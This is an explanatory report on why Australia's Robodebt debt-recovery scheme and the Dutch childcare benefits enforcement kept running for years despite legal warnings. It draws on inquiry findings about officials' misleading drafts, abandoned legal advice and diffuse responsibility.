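# Why harmful automated government systems keep running: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

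## What the two systems did and how long they ran

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt used computers to find and collect supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal arose from how the tax authority in the Netherlands enforced the rules of a childcare subsidy, from the subsidy's introduction in 2005 until 2019. In both countries the state demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing, and continued to do so for years after lawyers, officials and ombudsmen had objected.

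### The two systems

Robodebt was meant to save money by recovering benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed and ran it, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. Computers compared the income people had declared to DHS with the annual earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person gave no accepted explanation, the system used income averaging, dividing the annual figure evenly over fortnights and treating the result as the person's earnings in each one. The scheme covered current and former recipients, and benefits paid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the report's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian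 Times' *Report* (2023), DHS staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged earnings.

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for childcare, and is largest for those with the lowest incomes. The Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration pays the benefit in advance and handles checks and recovery, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the conditions. Enforcement targeted fraud, especially by childminding agencies that offered "free" childcare, but the tax authority demanded the money from parents. From 2009 it practised all-or-nothing recovery, reclaiming a year's entire benefit when part of the required payment or proof was missing.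 A parliamentary committee found in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) that a missing signature could be enough. The practice ended in late 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, withdrew its support on 23 October and the government introduced proportionate payments on 25 December.

Robodebt applied a fixed rule, simple enough to work out on paper, and used no artificial intelligence. It caused harm because it applied that rule automatically to people whose earnings varied from one fortnight to the next. Dutch enforcement combined a harsh reading of the law, human decisions and machine learning. The reading of the law determined the size of the debts. Human fraud teams investigated childcare providers, and officials then stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents before anyone had looked into the individual families. A self-learning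 risk classification model selected applications for staff to check by hand. The tax authority had adopted its strict reading of the law two years before 2011, when it acquired the computer system that made such checks possible on a large scale. Machine learning may therefore have affected which parents came under scrutiny, but it does not explain why a small error could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

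### How many people, and how much money

The most careful Australian count comes from the class action that recipients brought against the government, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021). Justice Murphy wrote that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's figures are slightly lower, with A$746 million repaid to about 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in debts written off.

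The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government's statement on receiving the report, gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims, without a breakdown. The difference may partly depend on who counts as a victim. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) separates people whose debts relied wholly or partly on averaging from people who received a Robodebt letter, supplied their own income details and then faced a debt that DHS calculated from those details. Only the first group can claim compensation. A count of both groups would exceed the judge's 433,000.

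Robodebt class members received about A$112 million in 2022 under the first settlement. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, says on its page *New robodebt class action settlement* that the court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026 with a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants.

The Dutch figures are less precise. In March 2020, state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen told parliament that the tax authority had classed about 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent between 2012 and 2019. Anyone with that label lost the right to a repayment plan matched to their means and had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments. A random check later in 2020 indicated that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases by that year's criteria. The range leaves out any families who lost a year's benefit without receiving the label,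 and it includes some people who had claimed other benefits. For 2005 to 2012 alone, unpaid claims against people with the label came to €192 million.

CAF 11, the tax authority's investigation of one childcare provider, first brought the affair to wide attention but was far smaller. It involved 232 families according to the National Ombudsman's August 2017 report, and 287 parents according to the government's December 2019 compensation figures. Ministers long believed that the problem was limited to this case.

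### Persistence and the timeline

Persistence means that a system keeps running after evidence of its failure has reached people able to change it. DHS made the original error when it designed a debt scheme around averaging. Persistence began when the scheme carried on after somebody with the authority to stop it had good reason to think that its debts were wrong or unlawful. A complaint that reaches only a call-centre worker is not enough to meet this definition, because the worker cannot stop the scheme. Better design and legal checks might prevent the original error, but they do little for people already receiving demands if warnings about a running system lead to no decision.

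The table lists the main warnings about each system. The Australian dates come from the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, except January 2015, which comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The Dutch dates come from the 2020 committee of the Dutch House of Representatives.

| | Australia: Robodebt | Netherlands: childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | Late 2014: DSS lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | 2009: the State Advocate, the government's legal adviser, sees room to reduce the benefit instead of cancelling it and recommends judging each case on its merits |
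| Later warnings | January 2015: DSS officials repeat the objection to DHS | Late 2012: officials advise the state secretary for Finance against reclaiming every year's payments in one case, then change their advice after a court ruling |
| | December 2016 to January 2017: the press and welfare groups report demonstrably wrong debts | August 2013: Social Affairs officials call full recovery a very severe penalty for parents whom providers had misled |
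| | August 2018: outside solicitors give draft advice that the law does not permit averaging of this kind | Late 2014: officials tell the state secretary for Finance that all-or-nothing recovery can cause parents serious financial problems |
| | March 2019: government lawyers advise that averaging cannot establish the debt in a pending court case | March 2017: a senior specialist inside the tax authority recommends compensating the CAF 11 parents |
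| | September 2019: the Solicitor-General advises that averaged data alone cannot prove a debt | August 2017: the National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of the CAF 11 parents and recommends compensation |
| End | 19 November 2019: the minister announces the end of debts based solely on averaging | 23 October 2019: the Council of State changes its case law. 25 December 2019: proportionate payments begin |
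| From first warning to end | About 5 years | About 10 years |

Department of Social Services lawyers gave their advice in 2014, before Robodebt existed. The scheme ran for about four and a half years, counting from the first pilot in April 2015 and including a pause in early 2017. The Royal Commission placed the decisive moment at the beginning of 2017, when in its view the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had become apparent. Counting from then, the delay in ending the scheme was nearly three years.

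The ten-year figure for the Netherlands needs more caution. The State Advocate preferred a proportionate approach but called the strict one "arguable", so the tax authority did not defy a clear legal prohibition in 2009. A firmer starting point is late 2014, when the responsible state secretary learned what all-or-nothing recovery could do to parents' finances. Counting from then gives five years, and counting from the Ombudsman's report of August 2017 still gives more than two.

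Sources also differ on when Robodebt ended. The Australian Prime Minister's statement puts the end at 2020, the year the government announced refunds. November 2019 is the better date for measuring how long the scheme persisted, because that is when DHS stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

### Three proposed causes

Opacity means that the people a system affects, or those who could intervene, cannot see how it makes decisions or what others have found wrong with it. Robodebt's debt notices, for example, did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not tell from them that DHS had spread a few months' wages over a whole year.

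Responsibility is diffuse when work is divided so that no person or body both knows about a fault and has a duty to fix it. The Dutch tax authority dealt with the indebted parents but believed that only a change in the law would help them. The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for the law, and its officials did not favour changing it.

An administrative routine is an established way of handling cases that staff follow without reconsidering its basis. For example, a caseworker who finds an unsigned childcare contract might set the year's benefit to zero because the office always does so, and never have occasion to ask whether the law requires it.

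The main rival explanations are that officials may have deliberately hidden what they knew and that governments may have kept going because they were counting on the money. The Australian budget package that contained Robodebt promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks in 2013 on the understanding that it would earn the sum back each year by cutting incorrect payments. These explanations can overlap with the first three. If an official does not share a legal opinion, the system is opaque to outsiders whether the official meant to deceive them or never thought to send it.

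### The inquiries and what they could prove

Most of what is known about who received which warning comes from official inquiries and courts, which had different powers and standards of proof.

The Dutch committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath over two weeks in November 2020 and could demand documents on certain subjects. Its remit excluded junior officials, blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles. The committee complained that the government supplied information slowly and sometimes incompletely. One relevant memo reached parliament the day after the last hearing. Several of the committee's findings about what ministers did not know rest largely on the ministers' own testimony.

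A second committee had a wider remit and held a full parliamentary inquiry, the strongest instrument available to the Dutch parliament. Witnesses in such an inquiry must appear and can be prosecuted for perjury. The committee held 40 hearings in 2023. In its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), it blamed government, parliament and the courts. Neither committee was deciding anyone's legal guilt or had to meet a court's standard of proof.

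In his 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy approved a settlement of the Robodebt case, which had not gone to trial. The government had admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. The judge thought the applicants could prove that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence to prove, to the civil standard, that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

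He wrote that without the documents that the Royal Commission later obtained. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in August 2022, could compel evidence. It issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents, according to its closing statement. Direct evidence of what had happened was scarce, so the commission relied heavily on emails and briefs from the time. It often decided disputed points about individuals on the basis of what was more likely than not. A royal commission cannot convict anyone, and Holmes referred a number of people to other bodies in a sealed chapter.

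Six of those referrals went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which examined all six people, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses through interviews and private hearings, and could order the production of documents. Its task was narrower than the Royal Commission's because it considered only whether the six had behaved corruptly in particular events of 2015, 2017 and 2018. To find corrupt conduct, the investigator had to be reasonably satisfied on the balance of probabilities, and Australian case law calls for stronger evidence when the allegation is more serious. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, and that four had not. The NACC did not refer the two to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court,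 and the remaining evidence could not establish an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

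## How Robodebt calculated debts, and how it was approved despite legal advice

### From tax record to debt

Robodebt used tax records that showed each worker's pay for a financial year (July to June in Australia) and the period of employment reported by the employer. In the version that DHS released nationally in September 2016, people whose declared earnings did not match these records received a letter telling them to confirm the employer's figure or explain the difference online.

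DHS averaged the earnings of people who gave no accepted explanation, and also of people who replied and agreed with the employer's figure, as the Royal Commission pointed out in the overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Many in the second group agreed because the figure was correct for the year. DHS had not warned them that it would spread the figure over fortnights in which they might have earned nothing.

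The system then recalculated the person's benefit for each fortnight as if they had earned the average. If DHS had paid more than the recalculated amount, it treated the difference as a debt. It could add a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee". DHS deducted the money from the payments of people still on benefit and required former recipients to agree to a repayment plan. Those who did not respond faced debt collectors and could lose their tax refunds.

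According to the summary by the Attorney-General's Department, about 60% of people in pilots in May and June 2015 did not answer the first letter, a much higher share than officials had assumed when they prepared the budget measure. DHS wrote to former recipients at whatever address it had on file, or through online government accounts that they might have stopped checking. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

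Services Australia lists four successive versions of the scheme, beginning with a manual process in 2015. In that first version, staff already used the tax data to raise a debt when a person did not answer. DHS therefore used averaging as the default before it had the website, which allowed it to apply averaging to far more people.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit, correctly declaring no earnings. The employer reports A$13,000 and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment. DHS would divide A$13,000 by 26 and attribute the resulting A$500 to every fortnight on benefit.

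Suppose also that the benefit rules ignore the first A$100 of fortnightly earnings, then cut the payment by 50 cents for each dollar between A$100 and A$250 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. These rates are illustrative, because the real ones depended on the benefit and the year. Earnings of A$500 would cut the payment by A$75 plus A$150, or A$225.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
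|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | Nil |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None, as DHS paid no benefit | A$225 |
| Total false debt | Nil | A$2,925 |

The 10% fee would bring the demand to A$3,217.50. The person's true debt is nil.

The error in this example depends on the employer's dates. If the employer had given only the first half of the year as the period of work, the average would have been A$1,000 for each fortnight worked, and there would have been no debt. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Even accurate dates would not have made the average correct for someone whose hours varied. Averaging could also miss real debts. Under the same illustrative rates, a person on benefit all year who failed to declare A$200 in every second fortnight would owe A$50 for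 each of those fortnights. Their average of A$100 would fall within the ignored amount, so DHS would find no debt.

Few recipients earned steadily enough for averaging to work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, presented the DSS data on the policy blog Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with income, less than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a financial year. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had variations of over A$200 a fortnight.

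Before DHS put the scheme to ministers, it had evidence that averaging miscalculated nearly all debts and inflated them overall. According to the Attorney-General's Department, DHS's analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amounts. The NACC cites a DHS memo from December 2014 recording that averaging increased debts by 13.06%.

### From investigation to default

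Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax data was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. DHS decided whether to raise a debt only after these steps.

Officers did sometimes use averages. The NACC traced the practice back more than 30 years, as a fallback when a full investigation had not produced enough information about fortnightly earnings. It noted that some averages were too high but that few people, if any, seem to have complained. The Royal Commission found that officers seldom used averaging, and that they usually did so with the recipient's agreement and when other information suggested that the result would be reliable.

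Robodebt kept the fallback but dropped the investigation that used to come before it. DHS now treated the employer's annual figure as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. This moved the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who might have to reconstruct earnings from five years earlier. DHS's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former employer they had been on benefits. Unlike recipients, DHS had legal powers to obtain the records from employers.

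*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* records that DHS staff also made it harder to get help by deliberately leaving the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters, so that people would have to respond online. To charge the penalty, DHS needed good evidence that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. In later internal advice, DHS lawyers also seem to have assumed that an averaged debt was itself evidence of such a failure.

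DHS wanted the change because it could not investigate most of the mismatches it found. In November 2014 one of its managers wrote that the tax data had flagged 260,000 people for the 2013–14 financial year, but the department had enough staff for only about 30,000 reviews. Averaging by default removed the slowest part of each review, obtaining evidence from employers and recipients.

### What the law required and what DSS advised

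Under the Social Security Act 1991, DHS had to assess benefits according to what a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight, so that people got support when they needed it. Someone without work in March was entitled to help in March, even if they had earned well the previous August. If DHS averaged their income across the two months, it would ask them to repay money that the Act had entitled them to.

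The Act permitted averaging in certain circumstances. In June 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the DHS compliance branch, cited one of the provisions that allowed it, section 1068-G8, and concluded that the legislation did not prevent wider use of averaging. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding of the section. Neither Ryman nor his manager, Scott Britton, was a lawyer. Both told the Royal Commission that they had seen no conflict with the law, because averaging gave a notional fortnightly figure and officers had "always" used averaging to calculate debts.

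DSS sought advice after the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014. On 7 November David Mason, a DSS policy official, replied that averaging did not accord with the legislation. He warned that the debts could be wrong in law and said he could not see how the government would defend them in a tribunal or court. If a recipient asked for a review, DHS would have to investigate the debt fully. On that basis, DHS could safely rely on an averaged debt only if the recipient did not challenge it. Mason also warned that the proposal might discourage people from appealing.

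The formal legal advice followed on 18 December and was much shorter. Simon Jordan, a DSS lawyer, wrote that a debt calculated from averaged income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Although the word "may" left some room for doubt, DSS officials told DHS plainly in January 2015 that the method did not accord with social security law.

Until then the departments had hidden much from each other. One DSS official told the NACC that she had found the proposal laughable, and another that it was so bad it made him want to swear. Neither told DHS, which probably thought DSS liked the concept. DHS was also guarded. When Britton emailed DSS an analysis of 866,857 mismatches that nobody had yet reviewed, Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager for compliance, complained that Britton had given away control of the measure. Britton withdrew the email.

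DHS also had its own lawyers, but it did not get their advice on whether the planned use of averaging was lawful. In July 2014 one of them worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that DHS tell people only that they might have a debt, without naming an amount. Ryman thought this would defeat the purpose. In January 2015 he asked the lawyers whether DHS could automatically apply an assessment if a person failed to act, and they answered without addressing whether averaging was legal. On 22 January his colleague Michelle Poel drafted a question asking directly whether anything prevented DHS from using averaged income in this way. Ryman told her to hold it because he thought the department was "very safe" on the policy advice it already had.

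### From the minister's office to Cabinet

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later he met Kathryn Campbell, the Secretary of DHS (its most senior official), and asked for options to protect the integrity of welfare spending. Withnell prepared the brief, supervised by a deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly. They included the averaging plan as one option, with a forecast of 866,857 reviews and gross savings of A$1.2 billion.

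The forecast was weak even apart from the legal problem. The Royal Commission pointed out that a mismatch did not necessarily mean DHS had overpaid anyone. The earlier manual reviews had also covered the most serious mismatches for each year, and had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money.

DSS sent its objections on 20 January 2015. Two days later Andrew Whitecross, a senior DSS official, told Withnell by phone that averaging alone could not show that DHS had overpaid someone in a given fortnight, and that small discrepancies were not worth pursuing. By Whitecross's account, which nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute the criticisms but replied that DHS lacked the resources to collect the necessary evidence and would not achieve the savings if it left out the smaller cases.

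That afternoon Withnell sent Golightly a new version of the proposal from which he had removed every reference to averaging. The table, based on the NACC's account of the drafts, shows how the description changed between January and the submission to Cabinet.

| Date in 2015 | Document | How it covered averaging | Whether the law had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Draft brief | Described openly, as "income smoothing" | Possibly |
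| 22 January | Withnell's revised attachment | No reference | No reference |
| 12 February | Minute to Morrison | No explicit reference | Yes, on the advice of DSS |
| 27 February | Amended budget proposal | Replaced by an assurance that income assessment would not change | No |

The warning about legislation was restored in the February minute because DSS had insisted on it. But DSS had also weakened its comments after Golightly objected to their force and asked why DSS could not simply write that the plan needed legislation. Whitecross cut back what he had written, so Morrison received DSS's conclusion without a clear explanation for it. The Royal Commission found that the proposal in the minute did involve averaging, but that a reader would not immediately have seen this or realised that averaging was why the law had to change.

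Morrison signed the minute on 20 February. He agreed that DHS should develop the proposal for the budget and continue to work with DSS on changes to policy and legislation.

Legislating would have been difficult because DHS wanted to recalculate benefits it had paid years earlier. A new law would have had to apply retrospectively, and DSS lawyers doubted that it would withstand scrutiny. Ministers were also looking for a way to avoid legislating. After a call with Golightly on 2 February, Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, noted a question about what the government could do without a new law. Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, testified that around 25 February Golightly told her Morrison wanted to implement the plan without new legislation. Golightly was not among the NACC's witnesses, so Wilson's testimony is the only evidence for this. Wilson said she replied that DHS could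 not change how it calculated income without a new law.

DHS now had to seek legislation or give up averaging. On 27 February Withnell met two DSS officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, and told them that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. Withnell admitted this to both inquiries, and McBride confirmed it. Britton, who also attended, told the NACC that he had not heard Withnell say this and would have been surprised to hear it, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan.

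At DHS, Withnell had Ryman delete the sentence explaining that the department would spread earnings evenly over the period of employment. Ryman replaced it with a statement that the new approach would not change how DHS assessed income or calculated overpayments. He also recorded on the checklist at the end of the proposal that the proposal required no legislation. A December 2014 draft had contained the same answer, and the NACC found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about it.

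DHS still planned 866,857 reviews, and forecast gross savings fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Given these numbers, the Royal Commission thought it incredible that anyone closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped. DHS could not have investigated that many cases in the old way.

DSS objected again in March, but less effectively. On 4 March one of its lawyers, David Hertzberg, advised that the package of measures would need at least some changes to legislation. The next day Kimber emailed Britton to say that the proposal had to mention this. Britton acknowledged the email, but DHS did not change the proposal. Another DSS official asked budget staff to pass a similar request to Ryman, who apparently never received it. Wilson, who had not seen Hertzberg's advice, told the NACC that the assurance in the proposal and the answer on the checklist had led her to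 conclude that DHS had accepted her department's objections.

The Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice, may have added to the confusion by separately advising that no legislation was needed to authorise spending on the scheme. This advice did not settle whether DHS could lawfully use averages to calculate debts. The NACC thought Ryman and Britton might have misinterpreted the advice, although Ryman testified that he had understood the difference between the two questions.

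On 25 March 2015 the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that examines spending proposals, approved the plan as part of a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments. The package was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The prime minister's department had asked officials to cut the package's description to three pages plus the checklist. A minister reading dozens of summaries had little chance of noticing that one left out how debts would be calculated.

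The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, separately from whether it needs authority to spend money. It also recommended that departments attach any legal advice on that question when they circulate proposals. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

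DHS had two further chances to reconsider averaging in 2015. In April, staff asked its own income-test section about the plan. The section's director, Emma Kate McGuirk, supported averaging as a last resort, provided that people first had the chance to declare their earnings for each fortnight. But the request had made clear that DHS planned to use averaging more widely than that. The pilots then showed how many people would not reply. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but in November Withnell decided not to send it. The Royal Commission considered it possible that Campbell had heard the results orally, or that officials were afraid to bring her bad news.

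### What the two inquiries concluded

Both inquiries found that Withnell had been deliberately dishonest, but differed on whom he had deceived. The Royal Commission concluded that he had set out to mislead Cabinet, since he knew that DHS intended to use averaging, knew of DSS's advice and had helped write the misleading description. The NACC found that he had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the departments were preparing the submission. On the NACC's finding, he misled the officials best placed to stop the scheme, which could make the legal advice ineffective even though no one had refuted it.

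The case against Campbell was less direct. Golightly had sent her the January draft, which described averaging openly. In March Campbell cleared the costings less than an hour after her staff emailed them. The Royal Commission thought it more likely than not that she had also read at least one draft of the budget proposal, since her office routinely printed documents for her. Campbell accepted that the proposal was apt to mislead Cabinet but called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Royal Commission did not believe an official of her experience could have overlooked the problem, and concluded that she stayed silent because she knew Morrison wanted the scheme and that the savings depended on averaging. The NACC found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

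The NACC reached the same conclusion about Morrison. The Royal Commission had rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him this use of averaging was an established practice. The February minute had warned him that the plan needed legislation, but the budget proposal a few weeks later stated that it did not. In the Royal Commission's view, he should have asked why, and by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled. The New Daily (2023) reported Holmes's finding that he had failed to meet his ministerial responsibility, although she accepted that his department should have advised him of potential legal problems. Morrison expressed regret for the scheme's "unintended consequences". The NACC's decision does not overturn the criticism, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

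Administrative routine helps to explain how the idea arose. Ryman had worked in a branch that already used averages when other evidence was unavailable, and in January 2015 he defended the plan as similar to existing practice. Staff used to averaging as a last resort could see the new scheme as a faster version of familiar work if they overlooked the investigation that was supposed to come before averaging. The Royal Commission could not conclude that Ryman or Britton had intended to mislead Cabinet, even though both had received DSS's objections. The NACC thought they may simply have been confident that no amendment was necessary.

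On 27 February, Withnell assured DSS that the proposal no longer included averaging. He testified to the Royal Commission that he had understood DSS's advice at all times. If he had regarded averaging as an ordinary and lawful practice, he would have had no reason to give that assurance.

The NACC's finding also helps explain why some DSS officials stayed silent, since they had received a false assurance, but it does not excuse them all equally. The Royal Commission accepted that Wilson did not know DHS would use averaging, but found that she had refrained from enquiring too closely because DHS was resisting her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal to proceed. The draft she received on 4 March still included 866,857 reviews, with no explanation of how DHS would carry them out without averaging.

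## How Robodebt survived the complaints and investigation of 2017

DHS released the national version of Robodebt in September 2016, and within three months complaints about it had reached parliament. On 6 December Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP, publicised the cases that people had brought to his office. Recipients shared their cases online under the hashtag #notmydebt. By early January press coverage was heavy, and some officials later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) they had never seen anything like it.

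Most complaints were about confusing letters and the difficulty of replying to them, but some critics had identified the fault in the calculation. On 6 January 2017, Peter Martin, a journalist at the *Sydney Morning Herald*, explained that dividing a year's wages by 26 overstated what people had earned in the fortnights when they received benefits. He added that officials who issued debt notices without evidence of a debt would be breaking the law.

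The next day the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, sent the article to Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services. Tudge told his chief of staff that it contained the clearest critique and had him pass it to DHS. He replied to Turnbull that DHS did not simply spread people's annual income across 26 fortnights, but conceded that since July 2015 recipients had carried more of the burden of explaining a mismatch. His denial was true only of people who had supplied their own fortnightly figures. The prime minister, the responsible minister and the department had therefore received an accurate account of the fault nearly three years before the scheme ended.

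### How DHS defended the scheme

DHS's main defence was that averaging was nothing new. On 4 January Karen Harfield, who had recently taken over the running of the scheme, sent a note to Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge. According to the note, the department had averaged incomes since at least 1981 and did so only when people gave no details, and the official guide to social security law supported the practice. Harfield, a former police detective, knew almost nothing about averaging. Specialists had drafted the note for her, including Jason Ryman or Scott Britton, both of whom had helped design the scheme.

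The note acknowledged that recipients now had to supply the correct information and that DHS no longer obtained it from employers, but it maintained that the method of calculating debts had not changed. This became the standard defence that DHS, and eventually DSS, repeated to ministers. On 10 January, a DHS lawyer searched the guide for support and told a colleague he had found nothing relevant. The colleague then pointed to two passages on calculating income.

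Harfield had doubts about how the scheme was going, and testified that around 4 January she suggested declaring a major incident, which would have let DHS check whether its original assumptions still held. She said Golightly angrily told her that such decisions were not hers to make and that she should do as she was told. Other officials who had worked under Golightly gave the NACC similar accounts of her management. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, but Harfield was a senior manager with direct access to the person in charge.

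The Australian Public Service Commission held its own inquiries into officials' conduct and concluded that almost all of those it examined had failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. Many had focused on delivering savings and overlooked the legal and ethical risks.

### Why the repairs left averaging in place

Tudge questioned DHS closely about the scheme in early January, but the answers were muddled. One of his advisers told him that the tax office supplied data for every fortnight, when DHS was working from annual totals. Golightly wrote in an email on 8 January that DHS calculated a debt automatically only if the person accepted the tax office's figure or did not respond. She ended by asking her colleagues whether she had understood this correctly.

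When Tudge met DHS officials on 9 January, they discussed the website, the letters and how to make replying easier. According to the acting head of DHS, Barry Jackson, nobody discussed the legal basis of the scheme, apart from a remark that it had operated this way for a long time. DHS paused the scheme that month to work on these problems. It changed the website to make it clearer that people could correct their employment dates and enter their earnings for each pay period. By March it was also automating the use of registered mail.

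These changes helped people who received the letter and could find their records, since DHS would calculate their debts from their actual earnings. Better letters might also reduce the share of people who did not reply, about 60% in the 2015 pilots, but DHS would still calculate debts by averaging income for anyone who did not.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended changes, and DHS later agreed to ask employers or banks for evidence in some circumstances. This restored a little of the investigation DHS used to do, but it could still base debts on averaging.

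### The legal advice that DHS never finished

According to the NACC, Tudge had asked DHS for advice on whether the scheme was legal, but he was mainly concerned with how it treated recipients. Jackson asked about the law more directly. His background was in property and procurement, and he was standing in for Kathryn Campbell, the Secretary of DHS, while she was on leave. He noticed that colleagues defended averaging by citing long practice rather than a particular law, and around 4 January he asked Golightly what authority DHS had to use averaging.

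The request went from an acting deputy secretary to an acting chief counsel and then to an acting general counsel, Mark Gladman. The people who normally held these posts were on holiday, and none of their replacements specialised in social security law. Gladman had a colleague draft the arguments for averaging and thought they were weak. On 10 January he proposed asking the Australian Government Solicitor for advice and drafted the request. Lisa Carmody, who had just taken over as acting chief counsel, confirmed that a suitable lawyer was available there.

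DHS never sent the request. That afternoon Gladman gave Carmody draft advice that was milder than what he had told her in person. It found "some reasonable arguments" for averaging and suggested that outside advice might be prudent. On 13 January Carmody wrote a more confident version and left out the suggestion of outside advice. She saved it among her unsent emails with a note that she had delivered a paper copy to Sue Kruse, the acting deputy secretary. Kruse denied receiving it. The NACC could establish only that a copy was among the papers waiting for Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, when she returned on 16 January.

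Another DHS lawyer, Glyn Fiveash, had meanwhile answered the question in advice about debts for a different part of the department. Fiveash had considerable experience of social security law, and on 11 January he wrote that DHS could not divide an annual amount by 26 and apply the result to each fortnight. One of the acting chief counsel had forwarded Jackson's request to him on 7 January and mentioned that Gladman might need help, but the lawyer drafting the advice for Gladman had not spoken to Fiveash.

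Fiveash's advice reached Musolino on 23 January, five minutes after she asked her general counsel for any existing advice on debts. She testified that she did not read the replies as they arrived but had her office print them for Maris Stipnieks, the general counsel responsible for social security advice. Stipnieks could not remember any such arrangement. The legal papers he collected for the Ombudsman covered how DHS ran the process but not how it calculated income.

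Musolino recommended a full legal review. On 21 January Golightly, worried by press reports of a possible class action, asked whether DHS needed outside advice but added that she did not want to "scare the horses". Musolino replied that no existing advice covered the whole process. Two days later Musolino sent another deputy secretary, Jonathan Hutson, seven questions for a review, including whether DHS could lawfully average when it had no other information. Golightly appears to have decided against the review. Musolino told the NACC that she did not know at the time whether there was a problem, and that she would not have been brave enough to confront Golightly directly.

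Responsibility was spread across several people, which explains much of this failure. Jackson had asked the right question but soon handed the department back to Campbell, Gladman had seen the weakness but was only filling in, and Fiveash had the answer but was working on something else. The spread of responsibility explains less about Golightly's choice, since Musolino had told her plainly that no advice on the whole scheme existed.

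The Royal Commission recommended that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department either have it finalised or record why it was left unfinished. This would make it harder to quietly abandon an awkward draft, such as the one outside solicitors gave DSS in August 2018. The rule would not have obliged Golightly to commission a review.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

On 20 December 2016 the Ombudsman's office gave DHS advance notice of an investigation, which it formally announced in January. At a briefing on 6 January, DHS told the office's staff that averaging was not new. The staff then asked the central question of which provision of the law allowed it.

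On 30 January the office sent DHS an outline of its report with some initial observations. Michael Robinson, who managed DHS's dealings with the Ombudsman, told colleagues that they could "effectively co-write" the report, because investigators short of time could copy wording that DHS supplied. Departments commonly correct errors in a draft, and Hutson did think that some of the outline relied on incorrect press reports. But he also wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness, where the scheme was weakest. He even objected to words such as "improve", because they suggested that something was wrong with the system.

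DSS had the most important document, its 2014 legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. On 15 January 2017 an official sent it to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, and Catherine Halbert, a senior manager who had taken over the subject a few weeks earlier. That afternoon DHS told them it used averaging as a "last resort". Wilson testified that this surprised her, because she had believed since 2015 that DHS had accepted her department's objections. When she met the Ombudsman's staff the next day, she did not mention the 2014 advice.

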